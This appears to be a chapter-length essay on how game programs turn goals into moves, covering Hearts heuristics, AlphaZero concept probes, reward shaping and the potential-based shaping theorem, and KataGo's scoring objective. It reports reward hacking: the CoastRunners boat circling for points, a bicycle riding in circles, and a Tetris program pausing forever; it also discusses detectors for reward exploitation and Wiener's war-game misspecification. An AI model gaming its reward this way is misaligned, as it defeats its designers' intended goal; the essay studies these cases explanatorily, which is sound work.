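Rosenbloom and Samuel translated principles into features themselves. In his thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mechanical Transformation of Task Heuristics into Operational Procedures* (1981), Jack Mostow studied how a program could do some of this translation. One of his examples was the advice to "avoid taking points" in the card game Hearts.

Hearts is usually played by four people, who each play one card to a trick. Players must follow the suit of the first card if they can, and whoever plays the highest card of that suit takes all four cards. Each heart taken adds one point to a player's score and the queen of spades adds 13, and players want as few points as possible. The principle "avoid taking points" gives players a goal but not a way to choose which card to play.

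Mostow's program, FOO, used definitions of the game and general rules for rewriting statements, while a person chose which rule to apply at each step. In shortened form, the derivation goes like this:

1. Limit the advice to something the player can act on now: avoid taking points during the current trick.
2. Replace "taking points" with its definition: winning a trick that contains a heart or the queen of spades.
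3. Replace "winning" with its definition: playing the highest card of the suit led.
4. Look for a part of this that the player controls. The player cannot choose the other cards, but can try not to play the highest one.
5. Allow for cards that the player cannot see. "The trick contains points" becomes "the trick may contain points", and "not the highest card" becomes "a low card".

The result is an instruction a program can carry out: when following suit in a trick that may contain points, play a low card.

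The second and third steps lose nothing, because they only replace terms with their definitions. The last step replaces a condition that guarantees success with one that makes it more likely. Suppose the nine and jack of diamonds and a heart are already on the table, and the last player holds the three, ten and king of diamonds. Either the three or the ten would avoid taking the heart. A program that plays its lowest card chooses the three, though it would often do better to play the ten and save the three for a trick in which only a very low card is safe. If the player's only diamonds are the queen and king, either card wins the trick, so playing the queen gains nothing and leaves the player with the more dangerous card.

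The first step causes a different problem, because avoiding points in one trick can be bad for the whole hand. In the common version of the game, a player who takes all 26 points scores zero and everyone else scores 26. An opponent may need to take a heart on purpose to prevent this. A person who understands why points are bad can see that the advice no longer applies, but the instruction about low cards does not include that reason.

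Mostow also turned the advice into a search in *Machine Transformation of Advice into a Heuristic Search Procedure* (1983). A program can check each way a trick might continue to see whether it would take points. This avoids replacing "not the highest" with "low" but takes more computing. A player leading from a hand of 13 cards cannot see the other 39, so each lead has 39 × 38 × 37 = 54,834 ordered sequences of three replies, before ruling out those in which somebody fails to follow suit. Mostow's method therefore discarded unpromising sequences early. The search still covers only one trick, so it does not fix the problem created by the first step.

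### General principles or concrete calculation

Strong players may not rely much on principles with so many exceptions. In *Secrets of Modern Chess Strategy* (1998), the chess master John Watson argued that modern players had moved away from general rules and judged moves by analysing each position. He called this rule independence. Traditional advice warns against backward pawns and knights at the edge of the board, for example, but modern players accept either when their analysis supports it.

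The argument for this view is that a rule summarises many positions, and a player who has analysed the actual position has better information. Adding exceptions to the rule helps only up to a point, because a rule that covered every exception would be close to a list of positions, and applying it would take as much work as analysing the position directly.

The usual reply is that players need principles to decide what to analyse. With 30 legal moves per position, there are 810,000 sequences of four plies. A player who considers three moves at each turn has only 81 sequences to check, but needs some way to pick those three moves before calculating. On this view, the advice against putting a knight on the edge affects how soon a player looks at the move, and calculation decides whether to play it.

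AlphaZero gives some support to this reply. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program used 800 search simulations to choose each move in its training games. If each side has 30 legal moves, there are 900 possible positions after one move each, so the search could not visit them all. The network's move probabilities largely determine which positions the search examines.

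This shows that general knowledge can guide calculation, but not that it takes the form of rules, since nobody gave AlphaZero principles of chess. A defender of Watson could say that strong players also choose moves from experience of similar positions and state principles only afterwards. People still disagree about whether such knowledge can be put into words without losing what makes it useful, and researchers have begun to study this by examining AlphaZero's network.

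### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, had learned concepts that people use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, which scores mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a side has both its bishops.

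They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each main layer of the network produced for each position. For each concept, they then fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the concept's value:

```
predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + b
```

Here the z's are the network's numbers, and the fitting method favoured probes that used few of them. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turned the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, they measured accuracy by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

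From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes of the tenth layer of AlphaZero's network predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts became easier to predict from around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network did some lookahead before the search began. Separately, McGrath and colleagues used concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material was the best predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

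Some concepts were hard to find, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The method could have missed these even if AlphaZero takes them into account, because it penalises probes that combine many numbers, and information about pawns may be spread across the board.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept either, because the probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues found a possible example when they examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the probe's prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish handles such captures in its quiescence search, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them.

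A probe also finds something closer to one of Iago's features than to a principle. A probe for mobility shows how mobile each side is, but not when AlphaZero would trade mobility for something else. Because the researchers have to choose the concepts in advance, they can find only concepts that people already have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have (a journal version followed in 2025). They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that the search favoured with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that separated them:

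```
v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   for every step t
```

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t steps of the favoured and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If AlphaZero favoured a line to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that worked, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, to leave out irrelevant information. Because the method compares lines of play, it can capture something about where a plan leads, which a feature of a single position cannot.

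Many of these directions might describe just one position or something players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating that concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

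Four grandmasters, including three rated between 2700 and 2800, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
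| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The first three grandmasters had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The final puzzles may also have been easier. No comparison group practised on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts or just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play.

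One concept involved improving a side's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one possible continuation, White gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still has the better position because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

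The example gives some support to Watson, since one pawn makes the usual advice against trading a queen for less valuable pieces fail. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn near its own king, and Schut and colleagues comment that concrete analysis overrode the general rules. They speculate that human players learn rules such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, which limit the moves they consider, while AlphaZero is freer to judge each position separately. This is also compatible with the reply to Watson, because AlphaZero may have general preferences that differ from human ones.

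The grandmasters had to work out the concepts from example positions and moves, without any stated advice. Schut and colleagues tried to interpret the concepts by measuring how they related to familiar ones. They linked the concept in the bishop example to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but a player cannot tell from these links when to provoke the pawn or why doing so works.

Learning from examples also failed sometimes. Another concept involved playing for space and active pieces even when behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-stage puzzle but missed a later idea in its plan. In a final-stage puzzle, he rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because he thought a rook move would let Black keep the extra material. AlphaZero's analysis continued past that move and showed that the rook was badly placed. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often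 mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final-stage comments but then chose another.

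## Rewarding points during training

A chess program can count material when it chooses a move, as Shannon proposed, or it can receive points for material while it learns to play. In the first case, a deeper search can correct a misleading count, as in the smothered mate. A program rewarded for material learns whatever play earns the most points, and more training makes it better at collecting them even when doing so makes it lose games.

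A flawed reward is also harder to fix than a flawed evaluation function. A designer can replace the evaluation function in Shannon's program without changing the rest. But a reward influences all the weights a program learns from it, so correcting the reward usually means training the program again.

### Why a win teaches slowly

It is safest to reward only wins, but Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that such rewards can be hard to learn from because they are sparse. Suppose a video game level requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A program that starts by choosing at random will finish the level about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt earns 0, whether it failed at the first choice or the last. If each correct choice earns a point, about half of the program's first attempts earn something, and it can start learning at once.

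A board game usually has a winner, so rewards are more frequent, but a program that blunders on move 12 and still wins gets the same reward for the blunder as for its good moves. It has to play many games before these misplaced rewards average out.

According to Booth and colleagues, designers typically choose rewards for intermediate progress by trial and error. They will notice this way if a reward prevents the program from learning anything, but they may not notice if it teaches a slightly different task.

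### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

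*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal therefore earns 100 − 3 = 97. If the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right between positions, the direct route earns 106, but a move right followed by a move left also earns 2 − 1 = 1. The program can always gain another point by making one more round trip before finishing, so it never has a reason to finish.

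OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes similar behaviour in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced and trained a program to increase it.

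The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

The same score may work well for people, because most try to finish a race whether or not it earns points. OpenAI suggested using this tendency by having programs imitate human players or learn from people's ratings of their attempts, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling. It also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that this reward could be wrong in a new game.

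### The paused Tetris game

Inferring what a player wants from a recording can also go wrong. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that monitored a Nintendo console's memory while Murphy played. The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, which hold data such as the score, the level and the player's position. Murphy assumed that rising values meant progress, so the program searched for bytes that tended to go up. It could also combine bytes in order of importance, so that moving from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counted as an increase.

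A second program then searched for button presses that raised these values. It kept 40 possible continuations, each up to 800 frames long, or about 13 seconds of play. It completed the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* every time but did badly in *The Karate Kid*, where a player wins by reducing the opponent's health, because it could only track values that went up.

In Tetris, the program stacked the falling pieces so badly that it cleared no lines. Murphy thought this might be because placing a piece earns a few points immediately, which encourages the program to place pieces quickly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the pause button in his recording to get through the menus. The program also paused for shorter periods in Bubble Bobble, where Murphy suspected that pausing looked like modest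 progress because some values, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists pausing Tetris among the behaviours of programs that learn from rewards. Murphy's program did not learn from rewards. It inferred its objectives from his play and then searched for moves that advanced them. The pause is therefore closer to the horizon effect, in which a chess program delays a loss it cannot prevent, except that the chess program eventually runs out of delaying moves and a game of Tetris can stay paused forever.

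Murphy's program also weighted each inferred objective by adding up the changes in its value from one frame to the next. While writing the paper, he realised that the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the last value minus the first. His code had mistakenly started from 0 instead of the first value, so it favoured objectives that were already high when the recording began. Correcting this greatly improved the program's play. The same cancellation makes it possible to reward a program for making progress without rewarding it for going in circles.

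### The potential theorem

The theorem applies to a learner that moves between *states*, each of which contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1.

A designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

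```
F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are best. Any policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

To see why, suppose a game passes through states s₀, s₁, ..., s_T. Discounted to the start of the game, the added rewards are:

```
  γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
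+ ...
+ γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position, so the learner cannot change it by playing differently. This holds for every possible course of the game, so it also holds on average when dice or an opponent affect what happens.

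Each policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. As Klassen notes, a policy that falls slightly short of the best one with the added reward falls short by the same amount without it.

In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move right still earns an extra 3 points, but a move left now loses an extra 3. A round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

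To preserve the order when γ = 1, the game must eventually end whatever the learner does, and Φ must be 0 at every ending. Another fixed number would also work if it were the same for every ending, since it would only add a constant. With γ below 1, a game can go on forever if Φ stays within fixed limits, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. But if such a game ends with a potential of c instead of 0, the leftover γᵀc depends on the game's length. A positive c then rewards the learner for finishing early, and a negative c rewards it for delaying.

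The γ in the formula must also be the one the learner uses. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, a set of simulated navigation problems, reward a robot in proportion to how much closer it got to the goal in the last step, and penalize it for moving away. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards and penalties around any loop cancel. But if the learner uses γ = 0.99, a robot that steps one metre forwards and one metre back forever gets a total reward of 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − ..., about half the reward for a single metre of progress. The error is small here, but the correct formula removes it.

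The cancellation also lets a designer combine several shaping rewards into one. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses a potential that rises as a simulated car approaches its desired speed and lane. When a manoeuvre takes several steps, a single shaping reward based on the car's states at the start and end equals the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for each step.

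Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, other than multiplying the original reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A different kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer needs to know something about that game to be sure.

### Material as a potential

Suppose a chess program learns without discounting (γ = 1), and Φ is its material minus its opponent's. Trading a queen for a knight gives a reward of +3 if the designer rewards only captures, but 3 − 9 = −6 if the reward is the change in Φ. The table compares the two rewards over a game in which nothing else changes the material.

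| Event | Payment for captures | Φ afterwards | Payment for change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program takes a pawn | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Program takes a knight | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Opponent takes a queen | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| Program takes a rook | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Opponent takes a bishop | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Game ends | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +9 | | 0 |

Rewarding captures gives the program 9 points whether it wins or loses, and it could get more by capturing more. Rewarding changes in Φ gives it a total of 0 in this game and in every other game from the normal starting position, where material is equal. Its overall reward then depends only on the result of the game.

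The smothered mate shows why the last reward is necessary, even though it looks strange for the program to earn 3 points for ending the game behind. White starts that position 1 point behind, gives up a queen and mates. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0. Without the last reward, the mate earns 1 − 9 = −8, while a draw with no further change in material earns 0, so the program would learn to avoid the mate. Setting Φ to 0 at the end adds 10 points to the mate and 1 to the draw. The totals become 2 and 1, so the mate is better by exactly the value of a win.

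Slides for a course at Brown University (2024) explain the theorem by saying that, without discounting, the added rewards around any loop of states must sum to zero. This test reveals the problem with the circling bicycle but not the problem with rewarding captures in chess, because a captured piece never returns, so no loop of positions can include a capture. The designer also has to check that different ways of finishing a game do not earn different amounts of added reward, which is easy to overlook.

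A designer could keep the reward for captures and make the reward for winning much larger. The opponent's pieces can never be worth more than 103 points in total. If the reward is 1,000 for a win and 0 for any other result, the program might give up as much as 10.3 percentage points of its chance of winning to make extra captures. A larger reward for winning lowers this limit, but never to zero. Rewarding changes in Φ instead makes the limit zero, whatever the reward for winning.

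### What the theorem does not promise

Under the theorem, adding changes in a potential to a reward preserves its best policies, even if the original reward is bad. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential and so changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. But OpenAI's account includes no separate reward for finishing, and the game's score seems to have been the entire reward. If so, converting the points into changes in a potential would have stopped the circling by leaving the boat with nothing to learn. The designers would first have needed to reward finishing.

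The theorem also does not guarantee that the program will learn faster. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. It makes the best total reward from every state zero, and any mistake lowers the program's reward immediately. In chess without discounting, Shannon's exact function f would be such a potential if rewards did not depend on the length of the game, but a designer who could compute f would not need to train a program. In practice, designers look for an approximation, and the features in an evaluation function are natural candidates.

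Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. In an example Klassen describes, a program crosses a grid to the opposite corner. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, and it moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is the number of rows and columns left to cross, divided by −0.8. At 10 squares from the goal it is −12.5, which is roughly the total reward the program can expect over the rest of the trip.

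In another example, the program has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is

```
Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5
```

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5. If the program could lose a flag and collect it again, losing it would cost as much as collecting it had earned, so it could not profit from repeating the subgoal as the boat did with its targets.

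A poor potential can slow learning. In Othello, a potential based on the difference in discs would at first encourage the program to flip as many as possible, and the program would have to learn from its results that this loses games. The theorem guarantees that the added rewards don't change which policy is best, but the program may not find that policy before training stops. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* cites an experiment in which a simulated two-legged robot learned faster with a potential based on reference movements, but the benefit depended heavily on the quality of those references. If Φ is very small, the added rewards provide little guidance, and if it is very large, a learner with poor initial estimates may take a long time to correct them.

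### Measures of progress in Pandemic

Since the theorem allows any potential, it does not help a designer choose a measure of progress. *Collaborative Agent Gameplay in the Pandemic Board Game* (Sfikas and Liapis, 2020) compared several measures in a cooperative game. Players travel between cities, remove disease cubes and collect cards to discover cures. They win by curing four diseases. They lose if eight outbreaks occur, if they must place a cube of a colour that has none left, or if the deck of player cards runs out.

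Their program planned five player turns ahead, used one of these measures to score the resulting positions, and changed its plan when the score improved. It did not learn from the measures, so the experiment tests which ones help choose good moves and gives only indirect evidence about which would work well in training.

Some measures recorded how close the players were to winning. One was the proportion of diseases cured, and another also counted the cards players had collected towards the remaining cures. Other measures recorded how far the players were from losing, such as the number of outbreaks or the number of cubes still off the board. The cube counts for each colour could be combined in different ways, such as by taking the average or the minimum proportion left. If one colour had 6 of its 24 cubes left and the other three had all of theirs, the average would be 0.81 but the minimum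 would be 0.25. The minimum is a clearer warning because running out of a single colour is enough to lose.

Sfikas and Liapis tested each measure in 100 games from each of ten starting setups. A simple scripted player won 8.3% of its games. The best single measure was the proportion of diseases cured, with the score set to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It raised the win rate by 120% on average across the setups. Measures of distance from losing did much worse than the scripted player when used alone, and about as well when the score also included wins and losses.

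But the programs that pursued cures also lost quickly. When a program used the plain proportion of diseases cured, its lost games lasted an average of 14.3 turns, compared with 21.3 for a cautious program that multiplied together the proportions of cubes left. Outbreaks caused 22% of the cautious program's losses, and a shortage of cubes caused 6.3%. For the program that counted cards towards cures, the figures were 56% and 24%. Since there are only three ways to lose, the cautious program must have lost most of its other games by running out of cards, having kept the diseases under control without curing them in time.

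The best program averaged the card measure with the minimum proportion of cubes left, and reduced the score by 90% after a loss. It won 29.3% of its games. On its own, the card measure had done worse than the simple count of cures, but it did much better in combinations, so a designer cannot find the best combination just by testing measures separately.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Sfikas and Liapis started with 10,000 setups and chose the ten from the 1,000 that were easiest for the scripted player. When they shuffled the hidden cards and changed the order of the players, the best program won 12% of its games.

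The cautious measures would be risky as rewards. If a program received points every turn for the cubes still off the board, it could earn more by surviving a long time than by winning quickly. Long games would have no such advantage if the program instead received the change in that number, treated as a potential and set to zero at the end of every game.

### Detecting exploited rewards

Designers who cannot be sure that a reward is safe can also monitor how the program responds to it. Shihab and colleagues tested six detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Asteroids. One detector compares the reward a program receives with its performance on the true objective, and flags an episode if the ratio of the two differs too much from the ratio in normal episodes. Others look for unusual sequences of actions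 or for scores far outside the normal range.

The detectors found 81.7% of the episodes that experts had labelled as exploiting the reward, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. These figures cover only the 2,156 episodes that experts labelled, which Shihab and colleagues also used to tune the detectors, with cross-validation. For the other 13,091, they relied on agreement between the detectors, which they acknowledge is circular.

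The researchers also tested ways to prevent exploitation, which reduced it by up to 54.6% in controlled tests but lowered performance by 9.1%. They expect prevention to be harder in practice, partly because false alarms are harmful and programs may adapt to the detectors.

Detectors that look for unusual behaviour can fail to distinguish exploitation from skill. AlphaZero's best moves surprised grandmasters, so a detector based on human games might have flagged them. A score limit could also miss real exploitation, since the CoastRunners boat scored only 20% more than human players on average.

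Comparing the reward with the true objective avoids both problems, but somebody has to define and measure that objective. Shihab and colleagues had a panel of five experts agree on definitions, such as completing the game for Atari. A measure can be useful for this comparison even if it is too sparse to train on. A program that almost never finishes a race learns little from a reward for finishing, but a designer who sees its score rise while it still fails to finish can tell that something is wrong.

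## When the victory rule leaves out what the designer wanted

A program that learns only from wins has no reason to pile up captures in chess or to circle a lagoon for points, as the CoastRunners boat did. It can still produce a bad result if its designer wanted more than a win. This rarely matters in chess, where checkmate doesn't represent anything else, but it matters more in games whose rules are written to represent something, such as a war.

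### Wiener's war game

Wiener raised this possibility in 1960, in the same article where he discussed checkers endings. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change too quickly for old wars to remain a useful guide. An army would have to train the machine on a war game instead, much as it trains its officers. If the rules for winning that game did not match what the country wanted, he argued, the machine would probably find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points", even if that policy sacrificed national survival.

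Suppose a game awards 3 points for destroying an enemy base and deducts 2 for losing one, but its designers left cities out of the scoring. In one position, an all-out attack would destroy ten enemy bases, but the enemy would respond by destroying eight of the machine's bases and every city. A ceasefire would preserve everything. The attack scores 30 − 16 = +14 and the ceasefire scores 0, so the machine calculates correctly when it chooses to attack, and it wins under the rules.

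A flawed rule leads to this only if some policy gains points by sacrificing what the rule omits, the machine can find that policy, and nobody stops the machine in time. Most omissions are harmless because no such policy is available. The rules of checkers ignore the players' comfort, for example, but a program has no way to win by making its opponent less comfortable.

In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave reasons to expect that the victory rule in a war game would be flawed. War games had always lagged behind real wars, and nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. People could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that such a war would cause. He also thought the guesses would be biased, because those who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose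 if war became pointless.

He was less thorough about whether a disastrous winning policy would exist. He relied mainly on stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The stories illustrate the danger but do not show how often a flawed rule leads to disaster.

Wiener observed that people usually reach their goals by checking their progress and correcting course. They lose this protection when a machine acts faster than they can follow, or when nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

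None of this requires the machine to learn. In the example with the bases, a program that looks one move ahead would choose the attack. Wiener's own example of a factory instructed to make as many bottles as possible involves no learning either. By the time the owner finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has a ruinous stock of bottles he can't sell. Wiener also thought that automata that couldn't learn were probably already in use for push-button warfare.

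Learning makes the danger harder to foresee. If a designer writes every instruction, someone can at least read them and ask what the machine will do in a given case. Samuel could not predict his checkers program's play well enough to beat it. But a deep search through fixed rules can also surprise its designer, so the difference is one of degree.

Wiener's remedy was to include survival in the definition of victory. If the designers in the example deduct 10 points for losing the cities, the attack still scores +4 and the machine chooses it. If they instead rule that no outcome without the cities counts as a victory, the attack no longer helps the machine win. Either change repairs only the omission the designers noticed. Wiener made the same criticism of fail-safe devices, which can make a pump break down harmlessly but offer little protection against a danger nobody has recognised.

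Wiener regarded ordinary games as the easy case because players may not know how to win but always know whether they have won. For translation, which is harder, he suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, then checking that the result matched the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. For example, if both machines left unfamiliar words alone, the first could pass by copying the English. He preferred to have an expert translator judge the output and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil.

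### Winning by more

The gap between the victory rule and the intended goal is much smaller in board games, but it still affects how programs play. Go and Othello both end with a score, and the victory rule uses it only to decide who won. Some players also care about the margin of victory.

Winning and maximising the margin can conflict only when a program cannot calculate results exactly, because a risky move may then win by a lot or lose. With exact results, a program that maximises the margin it can guarantee also wins whenever it can, since any margin above zero is a win. Iago could therefore safely choose moves by the final difference in discs once it could search to the end of the game.

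Suppose a Go program playing White is on course to win by about 10.5 points. (White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, so margins end in a half.) It has three moves to choose from:

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Margin if it loses | Average margin | Value under KataGo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.48 | 0.86 |
| B | 97% | 10.5 | 1.5 | +10.14 | 0.94 |
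| C | 70% | 30.5 | 11.5 | +17.90 | 0.48 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays A. One that maximises its average margin plays C and would lose many games it could have won. A program using KataGo's formula, explained below, plays B.

In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in the first game of their match in Wuzhen. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and takes the path it rates as most certain (VentureBeat, 2017). The narrow margin therefore doesn't mean that AlphaGo nearly lost. According to the American Go Association, the professional commentator Michael Redmond judged that AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early in the game.

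Hassabis's explanation covers points that AlphaGo gives up for safety, but the program can also give up points without making a win any safer. If one move is certain to win by 20.5 points and another by 0.5, AlphaGo's objective gives it no reason to prefer the first, because the chance of winning is the same. The lost points don't change the result of the match, but a student who copied AlphaGo's moves at the end of a won game could learn to waste points and later lose a close game that way.

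The objective can also guide a program poorly when it is behind. In the fourth game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which Lee won, AlphaGo's play collapsed once its estimated chance of winning dropped. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf lists some of its bad moves, including moves 87 and 161. They made threats that Lee could easily answer, and they lost points or used up future opportunities. A human player who is slightly behind usually tries to stay close and wait for a mistake. A program that gives nearly every move a low chance of winning has little basis for choosing a patient move over a wasteful one. This is a plausible explanation of one game, but Kierulf did not test whether a different objective would have prevented the collapse.

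Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo combines the two goals. If x is the final margin from the program's side, KataGo maximises the average of

```
u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)
```

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part rewards a better score, and c sets its weight. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days of training. The board's width, b, is 19 at full size. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the average score that its network predicts for the current position.

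The arctangent rises quickly near x₀ and then flattens. With c at 0.4, winning by 10 points more than predicted adds about 0.12, while winning by 90 more adds about 0.35, less than three times as much. KataGo therefore gains little by pursuing a huge but unlikely gain in score. The score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so even the narrowest certain win is worth more than any certain loss.

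Resetting x₀ keeps individual points relevant throughout the game. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 40 points ahead would be on a flat part of the curve, where a point counts less than a fifth as much as at the centre.

KataGo takes some extra risk to win by larger margins. In the example above, suppose A were certain to win by half a point. KataGo's formula would still score an alternative that could win by 10.5 points higher, as long as its chance of losing by 1.5 was below about 6%. A player who needed to win a championship game would not want to take that risk. These figures are approximate because the real program estimates the score term from a predicted mean and spread.

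Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap. Someone analysing a game wants to know that a move loses 3 points even if the game is already decided. In a handicap game, the stronger side starts so far behind that good moves may barely improve its chance of winning, but they do improve its predicted score.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. These predictions speed up training because the ownership result shows which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas a loss alone does not. A designer who cares only about winning can therefore have the network predict the margin without making it maximise the margin. Neither predicting the margin nor maximising it prevented the cyclic attack, and the versions of KataGo that Wang and colleagues beat already predicted both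 score and ownership.

Othello tournaments put winning first and use the margin to break ties. Rare Pike's *World Othello Championship*, a guide to the event, describes a tie-break named after the British player Graham Brightwell, which combines the disc differences from all of a player's games. A 48–16 win counts for more than a 33–31 win only when players have the same record. The guide reports that players try to widen the margin in games they have already won and narrow it in games they have lost.

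Even this arrangement can make a small risk worthwhile. A player who expects a tie for a place in the final may be sensible to give up a 1% chance of winning the current game if the extra discs make winning the tie-break much more likely. Maximising the chance of winning each game is then no longer exactly the same as maximising the chance of winning the tournament.

### Language models and the scoring of tests

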